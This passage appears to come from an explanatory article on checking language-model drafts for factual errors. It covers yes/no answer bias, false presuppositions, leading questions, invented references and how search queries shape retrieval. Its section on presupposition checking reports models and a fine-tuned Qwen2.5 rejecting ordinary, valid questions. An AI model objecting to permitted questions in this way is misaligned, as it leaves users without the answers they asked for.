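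The published counts for questions beginning "Do you disagree" don't fit well with Braun's conclusion that the models favour the word "no" whatever it means. GPT-4o's neutral answers imply 2,129 "no" answers to these questions, but it gave only 1,476. The other four models also answered "no" less often than their neutral answers imply. Across the wordings, the models shift towards rejecting the first label, though some may just have misinterpreted the double negative.

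A model's bias toward answering "no" also depends on what it knows. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, Song, Yu and Yoon (2025) sorted questions by whether a model knew the right answer, believed a wrong one or had no answer. They then posed each question in yes/no form and as a choice between two written-out options. They tested GPT-4o and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on seven datasets. When a model had no answer, the yes/no format increased its preference for the negative answer in 24 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. The bias was weaker when the model had some relevant belief, right or wrong.

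A model's "no" may therefore mean only "I don't know", and a fact-checking system that treats every "no" as a refutation would rewrite true claims about obscure subjects. Allowing the answer "unanswerable" reduced the bias, but it could also make models abandon correct answers. On questions it had shown it could answer, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 switched 60% of its correct "no" answers to "unanswerable", but only 9% of its correct "yes" answers. For GPT-4o, the figures were 7% and 3%. Asking a model to reason before it answered usually made the bias worse.

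Two other papers also report a bias towards "no". *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment* (2024) had already described it on reasoning problems rewritten as yes/no questions, and *RBCorr* (2026) found a moderate bias in every model it tested on yes/no datasets. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions usually gave more balanced answers.

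These results may not fully apply to a model that checks its own draft, because a model may reject false answers from elsewhere and still accept its own. For the datasets with short answers, Song and colleagues generated false answers until they had one that differed from the tested model's answer. This suited their purpose, but it excluded the false answers that the model would have written itself.

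*Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025) found that models from the GPT and GLM families judged true claims more accurately than false ones. This could be because the models tend to say yes or, more simply, because true claims are more likely to appear in their training data.

The clearest evidence that the direction varies comes from *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), in which Hasan, Greff and Grissom asked 29 models logic questions, such as whether someone who "might" be at a party will "probably" be there. The questions require no factual knowledge, and the researchers switched off or minimised reasoning where they could. The table gives accuracy for a few models on questions without negation.

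| Model | Accuracy when "yes" is right | Accuracy when "no" is right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 98.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.1% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.7% | 3.0% |

Sonnet leans towards "yes" and GPT-5.4-mini towards "no", while Opus and the largest Gemma are nearly balanced. The smallest Qwen3 answers "yes" to almost everything, so it would score very well on a set of mostly true claims. Anyone using yes/no questions therefore needs to test their model on both true and false claims.

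Negation lowered the accuracy of even the better models. Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered 78.5% of questions that began with phrases such as "Is it incorrect that". With phrases such as "Is it not correct that", its accuracy fell to 17.5%, and its share of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. People often use the second wording to invite agreement, so the model may have taken it that way. Closed verification questions should avoid that wording.

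*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) shows why asking a question both ways round may not be enough to cancel a model's lean toward one answer. Huang gave moral dilemmas to ten models in 23 configurations, asking whether they approved of an action and, separately, whether they opposed it. Huang also varied the order of the options and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels. On the scale used, 1 is the strongest possible pull in either direction.

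Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking had a bias of 0.70 towards the word "no" and 0.21 towards whichever option came last. Once Huang separated these out, it had almost no bias towards affirming or denying. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had an apparent bias of only 0.08 when the question was reversed, with an interval that included zero, but with the neutral labels it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42.

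Huang's remedy was to let the models state their decisions in their own words and have another model classify them. Two families of classifier agreed on 99.3% of the statements that both scored. In fact-checking, the answerer would similarly write what it believes about the matter and leave the verdict to the comparison step. Moral dilemmas have no answer key, though, so the experiment can't show whether this would make factual answers more accurate.

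### When a closed question works better

One practical advantage of yes/no questions is that a program can read the answers without further work. Answers to open questions have to be interpreted, and each interpretation is another chance for error. For example, "Washington" may or may not match "Washington, D.C.", and "the late 1950s" neither confirms nor contradicts July 29, 1957.

Some claims also have no single value for an open question to leave out, such as "Marie Curie did not patent her method of isolating radium." The question "What did Marie Curie do with her method of isolating radium?" might not bring up patents, so a closed question is more direct. Alternatively, the checker can offer two full statements, one saying that she patented the method and one saying that she didn't, and ask which is right. Song and colleagues found that this format reduced the lean towards "no" and was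 generally more accurate than asking for a yes or no. For three of their four models, just presenting "Yes" and "No" as options A and B usually helped too.

The best argument for yes/no questions is that a model can often recognise a fact it cannot recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested this on GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 with stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 at low reasoning effort gave the right score 50% of the time. When asked to judge a proposed score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the false ones.

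An open question used to check such scores would flag about half of the true claims, because the model often gives the wrong score. The closed question would flag a fifth of them and miss 12% of the false ones. A "yes" would have a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.12, or 6.7, far better than for the closed question in the previous section's invented example. A match on an open question would probably be even stronger evidence, since a wrong answer from the model is unlikely to match the draft's wrong score by chance.

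If two scores are in dispute, the checker can ask about each. Assuming the two answers are independent, Davidson and colleagues calculate that GPT 5.4 would accept only the correct score in 70% of cases, only the false one in 2.4%, both in about 10% and neither in about 18%. If it accepts both or neither, the checker knows that the model can't tell which is correct.

Their experiments on smaller models suggest where the gap comes from. They trained open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it, and they kept this ability longer when later training covered other subjects. The gap closed with enough exposure. So closed questions should have the greatest advantage on facts that the training data rarely mentions.

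The same experiments showed a serious weakness in yes/no questions. After the researchers trained the models on a new version of a fact, the models gave the new answer to an open question but said yes to both the old and new versions. A draft that names last year's champion or a former chief executive could therefore pass a yes/no check, when an open question would catch the error.

The large models showed a milder form of the problem. Davidson and colleagues asked about false pairings of songs and positions in the Billboard chart. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 rejected a pairing less often when the song had held that position the week before or after than when it came from elsewhere in the top ten. Errors in drafts are often near misses of this kind, so the 88% rejection rate may overstate how well the models would do on some real claims. More reasoning reduced the bias in Gemini 3 but made the GPT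 5.4 models more likely to accept both true and false statements.

### When drafter and answerer share the error

Hiding the draft prevents the model from copying an error in it, but does not correct anything false the model has learned. The draft and the new answer may then contain the same error, and their agreement will count as support for the claim. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes this criticism of chain-of-verification, particularly for specialised fields such as engineering, where the model needs detailed and recent information.

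Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, measured how often models accept wrong answers to questions about medical images. Six small open models answered the questions and then judged proposed answers in a new context. On average, they accepted 71% of the wrong ones. Every model was also more likely to accept its own errors than those of the other models. The odds were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were.

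The researchers then hid the proposed answer and had the model solve the problem again. In 79% of the cases where the first answer was wrong, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it, so answering independently would have exposed only about one error in five.

This looks much worse than the results for chain-of-verification, but in that method the second question was easier than the first. Jin and colleagues repeated the original question, so the model faced the same difficulty again.

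They did better with a narrower question. Their method has the model identify a visible detail on which the proposed answer and a rival answer differ. The model examines the image for that detail without seeing either answer, then decides which answer the observation supports. In a preliminary test, a version of this method overturned 23.9% of the wrong acceptances and 12.1% of the right ones. The full method's rate of accepting wrong answers was 14.6 percentage points lower than that of the best alternative that only hid the proposed answer.

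A model checking an image can at least look again, whereas a model answering from memory has nothing new to look at.

Repeating a question doesn't expose this kind of error either. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 more answers to each question a model had got wrong, and called an error self-consistent if all 15 repeated it. Across versions of Qwen and Llama with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between answers, but about as many self-consistent errors, or more.

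Closed questions also worked poorly on self-consistent errors. To test one method, Tan and colleagues asked a model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "True" to rate the answer. They measured how often a correct answer was rated above an incorrect one, where 50% is no better than guessing. For Qwen2.5-14B on science questions, the result was 67% when the errors varied and 53% when they were self-consistent.

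Using a different model to answer the verification questions may help. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This result covers one pair of models from 2024, and Llama didn't necessarily answer the rest correctly.

The errors of two different models are also correlated. Davidson and colleagues compared GPT 5.4 with Gemini 3 Flash on stock prices. Both were right more than 90% of the time, but they failed on the same questions more than twice as often as expected by chance. Models from competing companies learn from much of the same public text, so they will both do poorly on topics that text rarely mentions.

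For such facts, the answer has to come from outside the model's memory. In the biography test, Llama with chain-of-verification had a higher overall FactScore than PerplexityAI, which searches for documents before it answers, but PerplexityAI did better on the rarest facts.

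## Questions that presuppose the error

Suppose a draft includes the claim that Marie Curie won the 1912 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. She actually won it in 1911. A checker hides the draft and asks, "In which field did Marie Curie win the 1912 Nobel Prize?" The question leaves the field open but repeats the wrong year, and a model will probably answer "Chemistry" based on the 1911 prize. The answer matches the claim, so the error stays in the draft.

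An open question asks for one value in a claim and assumes the others are correct. It can expose an error in the value it asks for, but it exposes an error in the others only if the answerer notices it and says so.

### How to recognise a presupposition

Yu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *CREPE*, describe a presupposition as a condition that a speaker would normally expect the other people in a conversation to accept already. The standard test in linguistics is to negate a sentence or turn it into a question, and see what survives:

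- "Marie Curie's 1911 Nobel Prize in Physics rewarded her work on radium."
- "Marie Curie's 1911 Nobel Prize in Physics did not reward her work on radium."
- "Did Marie Curie's 1911 Nobel Prize in Physics reward her work on radium?"

All three take for granted that she won the 1911 prize in Physics, so this is a presupposition. Only the first states that the prize was for her work on radium, so that is an assertion.

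"Did Marie Curie win the 1911 Nobel Prize in Physics?" contains the error but doesn't presuppose it, because "no" is a direct answer. "What work earned Marie Curie the 1911 Nobel Prize in Physics?" does presuppose it, so someone who knows the prize was in Chemistry has to correct the question instead of answering it. In 1978, the computer scientist Jerrold Kaplan called this kind of reply a corrective indirect response. An answerer who never gives one will say something like "isolating radium" whichever field the prize was in, so the reply doesn't test the claim.

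The test can miss presuppositions that aren't tied to particular words. In Yu and colleagues' data, one person asked why today's high-tech world can't reproduce Roman concrete. The question implies that the obstacle is a lack of technology, but someone replied that the recipe had been lost. To find a presupposition like this, the writer has to consider what someone would need to believe to ask the question.

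### Leading and loaded questions

Simply Psychology's *Loftus and Palmer (1974)* defines a leading question as one that suggests the answer the questioner wants. Such a question makes that answer more likely, whether or not it is true. A loaded question presupposes something in dispute, so anyone who answers it directly concedes the point. The table applies these terms to checks of the claim that Curie's 1911 prize was in Physics.

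| Question | Presupposes | Leading? | Loaded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Did Marie Curie win the 1911 Nobel Prize in Physics?" | that there was such a prize | only if the answerer tends to agree with what a question states | no |
| "Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Physics, didn't she?" | that there was such a prize | yes | no |
| "What work earned Marie Curie the 1911 Nobel Prize in Physics?" | that she won it | yes | yes |
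| "In which field did Marie Curie win the 1911 Nobel Prize?" | that she won a prize that year | no | no |

Whether a question is loaded depends on which part of the claim is in doubt. The question about the field is harmless here because nobody disputes the year, but it would be loaded if the year were in doubt. Search queries can be loaded too, as some of the examples in RARR's prompt are.

Even a prompt that presupposes nothing can lead a model by crediting a claim to a source. Kumar and Chopra's *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) tested eight models on trivia questions with and without a note attributing a wrong answer to "the verified source". In every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been right without it. In most of the models, the same wrong answer had less effect when it came from a user who claimed to be an expert.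 A verification question should therefore not credit the draft's claim to a source. The risk also applies to chain-of-verification's final prompt, which tells the model that its own answers come "from another source".

### The barn that wasn't in the film

*Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (Loftus, 1975) describes four experiments in which a total of 490 people watched films of fast-moving events, such as car accidents, and then answered questions about them. One question asked how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn", although the film showed no barn. People who had answered questions of this kind were more likely to say later that they had seen the object. Questions that presupposed an object that was in the film had the same effect.

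Even asking people directly whether they had seen a barn made them more likely to report one later, although most said "no" at the time.

A question's wording can also affect what people later report about details it doesn't mention. Dixon's *Key Study* describes an experiment that Loftus and John Palmer published in 1974, in which 150 people watched a film of a car crash. The experimenters asked one group how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, asked a second group the same question with "hit", and didn't ask a third group about speed. The film showed no broken glass, but when asked about it later, 16 of the 50 people in the "smashed" group said they had seen some, compared with 7 of 50 in the "hit" group and 6 of 50 in the third. A question that presupposes a violent crash can apparently lead people to infer the damage that would go with it.

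These studies are mainly about what people remember later. Something similar could happen to a model when one prompt contains several questions, because a false presupposition in one question remains in the prompt while the model answers the others. A model can also accept a false presupposition in the question it is answering.

### How models respond to false presuppositions

CREPE, a dataset by Yu and colleagues, contains about 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Annotators checked whether the most popular reply to each question corrected something the question took for granted. About a quarter of the questions had a false presupposition. Some were in the main verb, as in "How exactly is current stored in power plants?" (current isn't stored). Others were in a supposed cause or property, and a few questions assumed that something existed when it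 didn't.

The researchers trained models of that period to detect these questions and scored them by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for questions with and without a false presupposition. A model that saw only the question scored 66.9. Adding retrieved Wikipedia passages barely changed the score (66.3), but adding the popular reply raised it to 75.6. People scored 85.1 with the reply and 70.9 when they had to search the web themselves.

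For 86% of the false presuppositions that the retrieval system missed, the passages it retrieved were off topic, didn't address the presupposition, or weren't direct enough. Some of the human errors reflect disagreement about what a question takes for granted. In another task, the models had to write out the false presupposition, and about half of the presuppositions they wrote were true.

Those models are long out of date. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested six models from 2025 on about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. Each claim was put into five prompts that took it for granted to different degrees. For the false claim that the Great Sphinx is east of the Nile, the neutral prompt asked the model to verify it, a stronger one called it widely accepted and asked for further evidence, and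 the strongest demanded a report confirming it. One of the six models, GPT-OSS 20B, also judged whether each response agreed with the claim, and its judgements closely matched those of human annotators.

The table shows how often the models disagreed with a false claim when reasoning was switched on.

| Model | Neutral question | "Widely accepted" | Demand for a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 79% | 63% | 30% |
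| Qwen3 8B | 80% | 70% | 55% |
| Qwen3 32B | 79% | 68% | 53% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79% | 67% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 75% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 76% | 59% |

The demands for a report aren't much like verification questions, and a model may comply with one simply because it was told to write something. The other two columns are closer to what a checker might ask. Describing a false claim as widely accepted reduced the rate of disagreement by 8 to 15 percentage points.

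The same wording made the models 6 to 14 points more likely to agree with true claims. This largely offset the additional false claims they missed, so overall accuracy fell by less than two points in every model. Someone who tested a question template only by its overall accuracy would conclude that the wording hardly mattered.

Reasoning helped only a little. Across all five kinds of prompt, the models with reasoning still failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of the false claims. They also gave fewer neutral responses, so their wrong answers were more decisive. On requests for an article, Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of disagreement with false claims fell from 74% to 68% with reasoning.

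Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which two of the models supported a false claim, along with the reasoning behind them. In 57% of the cases, the reasoning included doubts, but the model usually then made a small factual mistake while gathering support for the claim and built on that mistake. In 43%, it presented evidence selectively or misrepresented facts. Doubts about a presupposition can therefore appear in a model's reasoning but not in its answer, which is all that most checkers see.

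### One question, three wordings

Sathyanathan and colleagues varied how strongly a prompt presupposed a claim. Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, instead varied whether the presupposition was true. They used 817 questions about common misconceptions and had a model rewrite each one. A neutral question asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The correctly biased version first said that eating them is harmless. The incorrectly biased version asked, "Why is it harmful to eat watermelon seeds?" Another question in the set, "Which province in China did fortune cookies come from?", asks only about the province and presupposes that the cookies came from China.

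| Model | Neutral | Correctly biased | Incorrectly biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 27.0% | 34.4% | 20.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.2% | 65.9% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.8% | 53.2% | 49.1% |

The figures are the share of answers that were correct. The false presupposition lowered Phi's score by about seven points and Mistral's by about five, but barely changed Llama's average. Even so, Llama answered 57% of the questions correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others. Some of that could be random variation between responses. The improvement with a true presupposition is also hard to interpret, because the model may just have repeated the answer given in the question.

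When the models had to choose between written-out options, the three wordings gave almost identical results. This is a good reason to use such options only if the choice questions kept the biased wording, which is unclear. If they didn't, there was nothing to make the results differ.

Having several copies of a model discuss a biased question didn't solve the problem. In a related test using requests for evidence for or against a claim, Mistral answered 30% of the questions correctly under all three wordings. This fell to 12% when four copies started from the same wording, compared their answers and took a majority vote.

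Kim and Torr's remedy, MoLaCE, shifts the model's internal activity by different amounts along a direction associated with biased wording, then mixes the resulting predictions. In the test of evidence for and against a claim, this raised Mistral's accuracy on the harder of the two biased wordings from 52% to 79%. Its accuracy on neutral questions also rose, from 64% to 74%, so not all of the gain came from correcting the effect of the wording. Unlike rewriting the question, MoLaCE requires access to the model's internals, which a checker often doesn't have.

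### When checking presuppositions makes answers worse

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) found in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* that telling the answerer to look for false presuppositions before it responds usually does more harm than good, because the models also reject true ones.

They tested a range of methods on four benchmarks, including CREPE, using ordinary questions and questions with false presuppositions. A judging model scored each answer from 1 to 5. For a question with a false presupposition, a 5 meant the answer clearly corrected the presupposition. For an ordinary question, a 5 meant the answer dealt with the question normally, and a 1 meant it wrongly rejected the premise. The score for ordinary questions therefore measures unnecessary objections, not whether the answer was right.

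Methods that did better on one kind of question generally did worse on the other. To estimate the overall effect, the researchers labelled 100 questions that people had put to a chatbot and found false presuppositions in about 13% of them. They then weighted the scores accordingly:

overall score = 0.13 × score on false-presupposition questions + 0.87 × score on ordinary questions

The table applies this formula to the published score distributions for Gemini 3 Flash on a benchmark of questions about cancer, without retrieved passages.

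| Method | False presupposition | Ordinary | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 2.19 | 5.00 | 4.63 |
| Ask whether the question has a false assumption, then answer | 4.70 | 1.21 | 1.66 |
| List the presuppositions, check each one, then answer | 3.30 | 3.87 | 3.80 |
| Use instructions tuned on both kinds of question | 3.01 | 4.89 | 4.65 |

Listing and checking presuppositions raised the score by 1.11 points on questions with a false presupposition and lowered it by 1.13 on ordinary questions. On these figures, it would be worthwhile only if at least about half of all questions had a false presupposition. The share was 13% in a sample of 100, which is too small to give a precise figure, but 13% is far enough below half to conclude that checking every question isn't worthwhile. The share could be higher in specialised fields.

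Wang and colleagues conclude that answering directly is the best method overall, but in this case the tuned instructions did about as well and caught more of the false presuppositions. An automatic procedure had tuned them on both ordinary questions and questions with false presuppositions, so it could penalise unnecessary objections. When the same procedure used only questions with false presuppositions, it produced instructions that led Gemini to challenge most of the ordinary questions.

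Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on selected examples, could be even worse. A version of Qwen2.5 fine-tuned to spot false presuppositions rejected every ordinary question about cancer. All the cancer questions in its training data had false presuppositions, while the ordinary questions came from general science, so the model may have learned to object whenever cancer came up.

The main weakness was in judging the presuppositions. When Wang and colleagues gave Gemini the correct list of presuppositions for the cancer questions, it rejected 93 of the 100 false ones but also 78 of the 116 true ones. A rejection was therefore very weak evidence that a presupposition was false, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 (0.93 / 0.67). With reasoning switched on, Gemini rejected 91 of the 116 true ones. It did better on simple facts from a database when it could search the web, with a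 ratio of about 4.

The prompt for this step allowed only the answers "true" and "false". A model that couldn't confirm a presupposition still had to choose one of them, which may account for some of the rejections. A checker that judges presuppositions should at least allow the verdict "not enough information".

The balance can differ when the questions come from a draft with many errors. But the result is a good reason not to rely on the answerer to object. Removing the doubtful presupposition from the question is safer, because the writer can do this without deciding whether the presupposition is true.

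### Repairing a question

A loaded verification question can be repaired in four steps:

1. List what the question takes for granted. It can help to turn the question into a statement first, as one of the methods in the study by Wang and colleagues does.
2. Replace each doubtful value with a question word, one at a time.
3. Ask whether the thing exists or the event happened before asking for details.
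4. Ask again, holding a different part of the claim fixed.

"What work earned Marie Curie the 1911 Nobel Prize in Physics?" takes for granted that there was a 1911 prize in Physics and that Curie won it. Its doubtful values are the person, the year and the field. The steps produce these questions, with the existence question moved to the front:

| Question | Taken from the draft | Correct answer |
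|---|---|---|
| "Which Nobel Prizes, if any, did Marie Curie win?" | person | Physics in 1903 and Chemistry in 1911 |
| "In which field did Marie Curie win the 1911 Nobel Prize?" | person and year | Chemistry |
| "In which year did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize in Physics?" | person and field | 1903 |
| "Who won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Physics?" | year and field | Wilhelm Wien |

The words "if any" let the answerer say that she won none, which would make the questions about her prizes pointless. Each of the other three questions can expose the error, but they suggest different corrections. The draft could have the wrong field for the 1911 prize, the wrong year for her Physics prize, or the wrong winner for Wien's prize. Which correction is right depends on the surrounding text. If it goes on to discuss the isolation of radium, the field is probably wrong.

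Changing the fixed part also catches the error in the 1912 example. "In which year did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry?" should get the answer 1911, which conflicts with the draft.

Each extra question gives the answerer another chance to make a mistake, so a checker that flags a claim after any mismatch will raise more false alarms. Asking all four makes most sense when the claim matters or when the first answers conflict.

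### A paper that may not exist

The procedure is hardest to apply to an invented reference. Language models sometimes cite nonexistent papers with plausible titles. "Who wrote this paper?" presupposes that the paper exists, and so do questions about its date, journal and findings. The checker can ask whether the paper exists, but that question has to repeat the doubtful title, so it is closed and depends on the answerer being willing to say no.

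Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, compared the two approaches. They asked each of six models for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics, and counted a reference as invented if a web search for its exact title found nothing. Their labels matched those of each of four human experts on at least 99 of 100 references. By this measure, GPT-4 invented 47% of its titles, and the other models invented a larger share.

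In the direct method, the researchers asked the model whether the reference existed. They sampled ten answers to each of three versions of the question and scored the reference by the share of yes answers. In the indirect method, they asked the model three times, in separate sessions, who the authors were. The model then compared the lists in pairs and estimated how much the names overlapped. Neither method used a search engine or any other outside source.

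One title was "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". A model answered yes when asked whether the paper existed. When asked who wrote it, the model gave Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in one session, and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another.

Both answers accept the false presupposition, and neither would reveal the problem by itself, but the disagreement between them is evidence of it. A model that has learned who wrote a real paper should give the same names each time, but for an invented paper it has no stored list to recall and may pick different experts from the field on each attempt. Agrawal and colleagues took the idea from investigative interviewing, in which detectives question witnesses separately and ask them to describe what they saw.

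The researchers compared the methods by the probability that a real reference would score higher than an invented one, where 0.5 is chance. For GPT-4, the indirect method (0.878) and the simplest direct question (0.887) were practically tied. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, the indirect method was the best single approach. Combining direct and indirect questions worked best for every model, although no method worked well on the smaller Llama models. All six models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current models invent references or how well they would detect them.

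Consistent answers can still be wrong. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and all three times named its authors as Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. When an invented title resembles a real one, the likely authors are easy to guess, so agreement between the answers doesn't show that the reference exists. The method can also flag a real paper if the model recognises the title but can't recall who wrote it.

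The final step of the repair procedure may help with the lookalike titles. The checker can name the authors but not the title, and ask "Which books did Hillier and Lieberman write together?" If the answer gives only the shorter title, the reference needs a closer look. Agrawal and colleagues didn't test this kind of question, and it would be weaker for authors with long publication lists, because a model could easily leave out a real paper. They point out that a publication index would detect invented references more accurately than any of these questions.

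## How the wording of a search query selects the evidence

A model answers a verification question, whereas a search engine returns documents that someone still has to read and compare with the claim. The wording of the query helps determine which documents come back, but it can't change what is already written in them.

If the search string is "Marie Curie 1911 Nobel Prize Physics", a page that repeats the draft's error contains all six terms, while a page that describes only the 1911 prize in Chemistry may contain five. Other things being equal, the page with the error ranks higher. This probably does little harm for Curie, because many accurate pages discuss her, but it matters more for claims that few reliable pages discuss.

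### Matching words and matching meaning

Sparse retrieval, which matches words, gives rare ones more weight, so copying a distinctive phrase from a draft into a query makes pages containing that phrase rank much higher. Dense retrieval compares meanings, but Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) found in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* that it is still quite sensitive to exact wording. They compared the scores that dense retrievers gave to pairs of documents that differed in one respect. For "When was Seyhun born?", a document about "Seyhun" scored higher than one about "Houshang Seyhoun", although both were about the same architect and gave his date of birth. The retrievers also gave higher scores to short documents, documents that repeated the name in the query, and documents with the matching sentence at the start.

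When the researchers combined several of these features in a document that lacked the answer, even the best retrievers chose the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. For a question about who published the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the retrievers favoured a document that named the game three times but never its publisher. The researchers designed these documents to expose the weakness, so the figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary searches fail.

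Dense retrieval isn't completely neutral even when the query leaves out the doubtful value. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, gave eight retrievers questions such as "What is the country of citizenship of Mukul Roy?" along with two short passages, one giving his citizenship as India and the other as Bulgaria. They used only cases in which the language model inside the retriever assigned a higher probability to the usual answer, here India, than to the alternative.

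Both passages address the question equally well, so a retriever unaffected by the answer would rank each one higher about half the time. The eight retrievers ranked the passage with the usual answer higher in 62.5% to 94.6% of cases, and the largest model, Qwen3-Embedding with 8 billion parameters, had the highest rate. A harder test paired passages such as "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria" and "Mukul Roy died in India". Qwen3-Embedding ranked the passage with the usual answer higher in 65% of these cases, even though that passage was about something else.

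The retriever's preference for the usual answer often helps, because that answer is usually right. But if the retriever's model has learned an outdated fact or a popular misconception, a neutral question may still bring back pages that repeat it. The test sentences came from templates, and the effect could be weaker among real pages, which differ in many other ways.

### RARR, step by step

Much of the evidence on queries written to check a model's draft comes from RARR, short for Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, built it around PaLM, a Google model of that year with 540 billion parameters. It works in four steps:

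1. **Question generation.** A prompt with six worked examples asks PaLM to write questions about the draft. The system does this three times and merges the lists, so a question missing from one list may appear in another.
2. **Retrieval.** Each question goes to Google Search as a query. The system takes five pages, divides them into overlapping snippets of four sentences, and uses a separate model to rate how relevant each snippet is to the query. It keeps the best one.
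3. **Agreement check.** PaLM states the answer to the question that the draft implies and the answer that the snippet implies, then judges whether they match.
4. **Edit.** If they don't match, PaLM picks out the words that need to change and rewrites the draft around them, changing as little else as possible. The system rejects an edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the text.

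The system checks the snippets one at a time, each against the draft as revised by any earlier edits. At the end, it attaches up to five snippets to the text as supporting evidence.

One worked example in the prompts starts from a draft about the nasal cycle, the shift of airflow from one nostril to the other. According to the draft, the nose switches about every 45 minutes during sleep. The query "How often do your nostrils switch?" leaves out the 45 minutes, and it returns a snippet about a small 2016 study in which the average was about two hours. This conflicts with the draft, so the edit replaces "45 minutes" with "2 hours" and changes nothing else.

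The example also contains an apparently unnoticed mistake. The query left out "when you sleep" along with the doubtful number, and the snippet doesn't mention sleep. It therefore doesn't support the edited draft's claim that people switch nostrils every two hours when they sleep. A query needs to omit the value in doubt but keep the conditions that the value depends on.

Gao and colleagues had human raters judge whether at least one snippet fully supported each sentence. For PaLM's answers to Natural Questions, a set of real questions from Google users, RARR raised the share of fully supported sentences from 35.4% to 43.4%. It raised the share from 24.5% to 31.5% on StrategyQA, where answers take several steps of reasoning, and from 13.2% to 28.3% on QReCC, a set of conversations. On all three, the raters found it kept the original intent in at least 90% of passages. An earlier editing system,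 EFEC, reached 48.3% on Natural Questions but kept the intent in only 16% of passages, often because it cut the text to one sentence.

The agreement check prevents some bad edits. Without it, the system changed the stated cause of a starfish's arrival at the Great Barrier Reef from ocean currents to ballast water, because it had found a snippet on how invasive species travel in general.

### Generated questions against the draft's own sentences

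Writing questions takes extra work, and a simpler system could search for the draft's own words. Gao and colleagues compared RARR's questions with two such alternatives, which used each sentence or the whole passage as a query. They scored the results automatically, using three measures:

attribution = average, over the sentences, of the highest support score from any snippet

preservation = 1 − (characters changed / length of the original)

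combined score = 2 × attribution × preservation / (attribution + preservation)

A model trained to judge whether one text follows from another supplied the support scores. The table gives all the values as percentages.

| Passages | Query | Attribution before editing | Attribution after editing | Preservation | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | generated questions | 45.6 | 54.9 | 89.6 | 68.1 |
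| Natural Questions | each sentence | 49.1 | 52.1 | 97.0 | 67.8 |
| Natural Questions | whole passage | 45.4 | 47.2 | 98.4 | 63.8 |
| StrategyQA | generated questions | 37.6 | 45.1 | 89.9 | 60.0 |
| StrategyQA | each sentence | 43.7 | 44.3 | 98.8 | 61.2 |
| StrategyQA | whole passage | 39.4 | 30.3 | 98.8 | 46.4 |
| QReCC | generated questions | 18.8 | 29.4 | 80.2 | 43.1 |
| QReCC | each sentence | 19.0 | 19.6 | 97.0 | 32.6 |
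| QReCC | whole passage | 19.7 | 20.6 | 96.3 | 34.0 |

On the combined score, questions and sentences were practically tied for two of the three sets. When the researchers ran RARR three times on the Natural Questions passages, the score had a standard deviation of 1.0, so a gap of 0.3 between two single runs is too small to show a difference. Sentences led by 1.2 points on StrategyQA, but that could easily be chance too.

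The 10.5-point gap on QReCC is too large for that, but it may have little to do with neutral wording. Answers in a conversation use many pronouns, and a sentence such as "He retired the following year" is useless as a search query. The model that wrote the questions had the earlier turns as input, so it could replace "he" with a name.

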